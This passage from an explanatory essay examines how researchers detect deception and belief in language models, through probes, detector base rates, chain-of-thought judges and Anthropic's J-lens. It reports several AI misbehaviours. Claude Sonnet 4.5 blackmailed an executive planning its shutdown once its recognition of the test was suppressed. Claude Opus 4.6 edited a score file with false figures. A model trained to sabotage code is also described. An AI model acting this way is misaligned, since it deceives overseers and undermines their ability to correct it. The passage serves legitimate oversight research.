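In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and included 20 others that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier news.

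This could mean the model still represented most of the claims as false. But Slocum and colleagues warn that a claim can look different internally without the model disbelieving it. Their documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was. Behaviour did not always settle what the model believed either. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case, and a single probe score cannot describe it.

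### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that transfers perfectly may be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that it catches 95 per cent of lies, wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, and monitors a model that lies once in every 1,000 answers. Out of 100,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
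| Honest answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are correct, because honest answers are so common that 1 per cent of them far outnumber 95 per cent of the lies. If one answer in ten were a lie, as might happen in a test designed to provoke lying, 91 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A success rate from such a test is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm in ordinary use.

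Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the few lies the detector still misses. If it flagged only 0.1 per cent of honest answers, 49 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Alternatively, two detectors with the original error rates could both be required to flag an answer. This would raise the figure to 90 per cent, provided their errors were independent. Two probes that both flag disobedience as dishonesty would often be wrong about the same answers.

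Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on how people use the alarms. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that detectors will be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what it believes. An auditor who read only the 1,094 flagged answers out of 100,000 would find 95 of the 100 lies, which supports the weak hope. But someone who treated each alarm as proof would make about ten false accusations for every correct one.

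The strong hope also requires a better detector than anyone has shown to work across different kinds of lie. The detector in this example has a balanced accuracy of 0.97. The best detector that Cooney and colleagues built from a single layer's activations reached 0.91 on GLM 5.1, a recent open-weight model, and that was for lies the model was prompted to tell.

### Written reasoning is output

The most successful detector in Cooney and colleagues' experiment on secrets was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reply and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it replies) rather than activations. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82. In one case, the tested model had written in its chain of thought that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this.

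A chain of thought is behavioural evidence, even if it looks private, because it consists of tokens the model produced. The judge had an unfair advantage here because the researchers had used the same written reasoning to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs.

Researchers sometimes use a model's written reasoning to decide which of its replies to label as deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts this for current models, which are much less capable when they cannot write out their thoughts. But the method would label a deceptive reply as honest if the model did not write about the deception. A detector trained on those labels might learn only to recognise talk about deceiving people, and researchers could not use the same labels to check whether it had learned anything more.

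### Words that a model is ready to say

Developers have also begun to report activations that seem to reveal information missing from a model's output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises research on several versions of Claude. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

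The method measures how a tiny change to an activation *h* at one layer affects the final layer, both at that position in the text and at later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Multiplying *J* by *h* estimates the activation's usual effect on the final layer, and the model's last step converts the result into a score, or logit, for each token. Suppose one unit of some pattern usually raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 and the score for "ant" by 0.1. If we ignore a rescaling step, an activation with four units of the pattern would add 2 to the score for "spider" and 0.4 to the score for "ant".

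Averaging separates what a model is generally ready to say from what it is about to say. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, so the pattern influenced the answer.

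Only part of what a model processes takes this form. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude called the language French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A J-lens reading could therefore miss information that guides the output. The paper also describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. The basic version covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

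These readings are internal evidence, unlike a chain of thought, but they fit surprisingly well with dispositionalism. The lens identifies a pattern by what it disposes the model to say, much as the fourth condition for belief* does. A reading of "spider" reveals a disposition that the printed answer did not. It remains an open question whether the pattern has any content beyond that disposition.

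### Signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic used the J-lens on a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model could use the affair for blackmail, but it never did. Before it had written anything, however, the J-lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off patterns of this kind and ran the test again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

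This is direct evidence that good behaviour in a test can depend on an internal state that the output does not mention. Anthropic is appropriately cautious, saying only that recognising the test may have been part of the reason for the good behaviour. As with other interventions, the conclusion holds only if removing unrelated patterns of similar strength has no such effect. The result also doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in a real situation, because the model may reason differently when the concept "fake" is removed than when it is available but doesn't apply.

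In another case, from pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that recorded it. The J-lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" while it typed the false figures. Anthropic interprets "realistic" as a probable sign that the model wanted the figures to look plausible. The words suggest that the model represented its action as manipulation, but they don't establish its aim. As with Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans", a list of active words doesn't show how they combine or what attitude the model takes to them.

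Anthropic also examined a model that other researchers had trained in a way that led it to sabotage code. Even when the request was ordinary and the model's output looked unremarkable, the J-lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its reply. It showed nothing similar in an unmodified model given the same kind of request. The researchers already knew which model had the corrupted goal. To use such words to detect a corrupted goal in a model with unknown goals, they would also need to measure how often the words appear when a model is doing nothing wrong, such as when it writes a crime story or checks a company's accounts for fraud.
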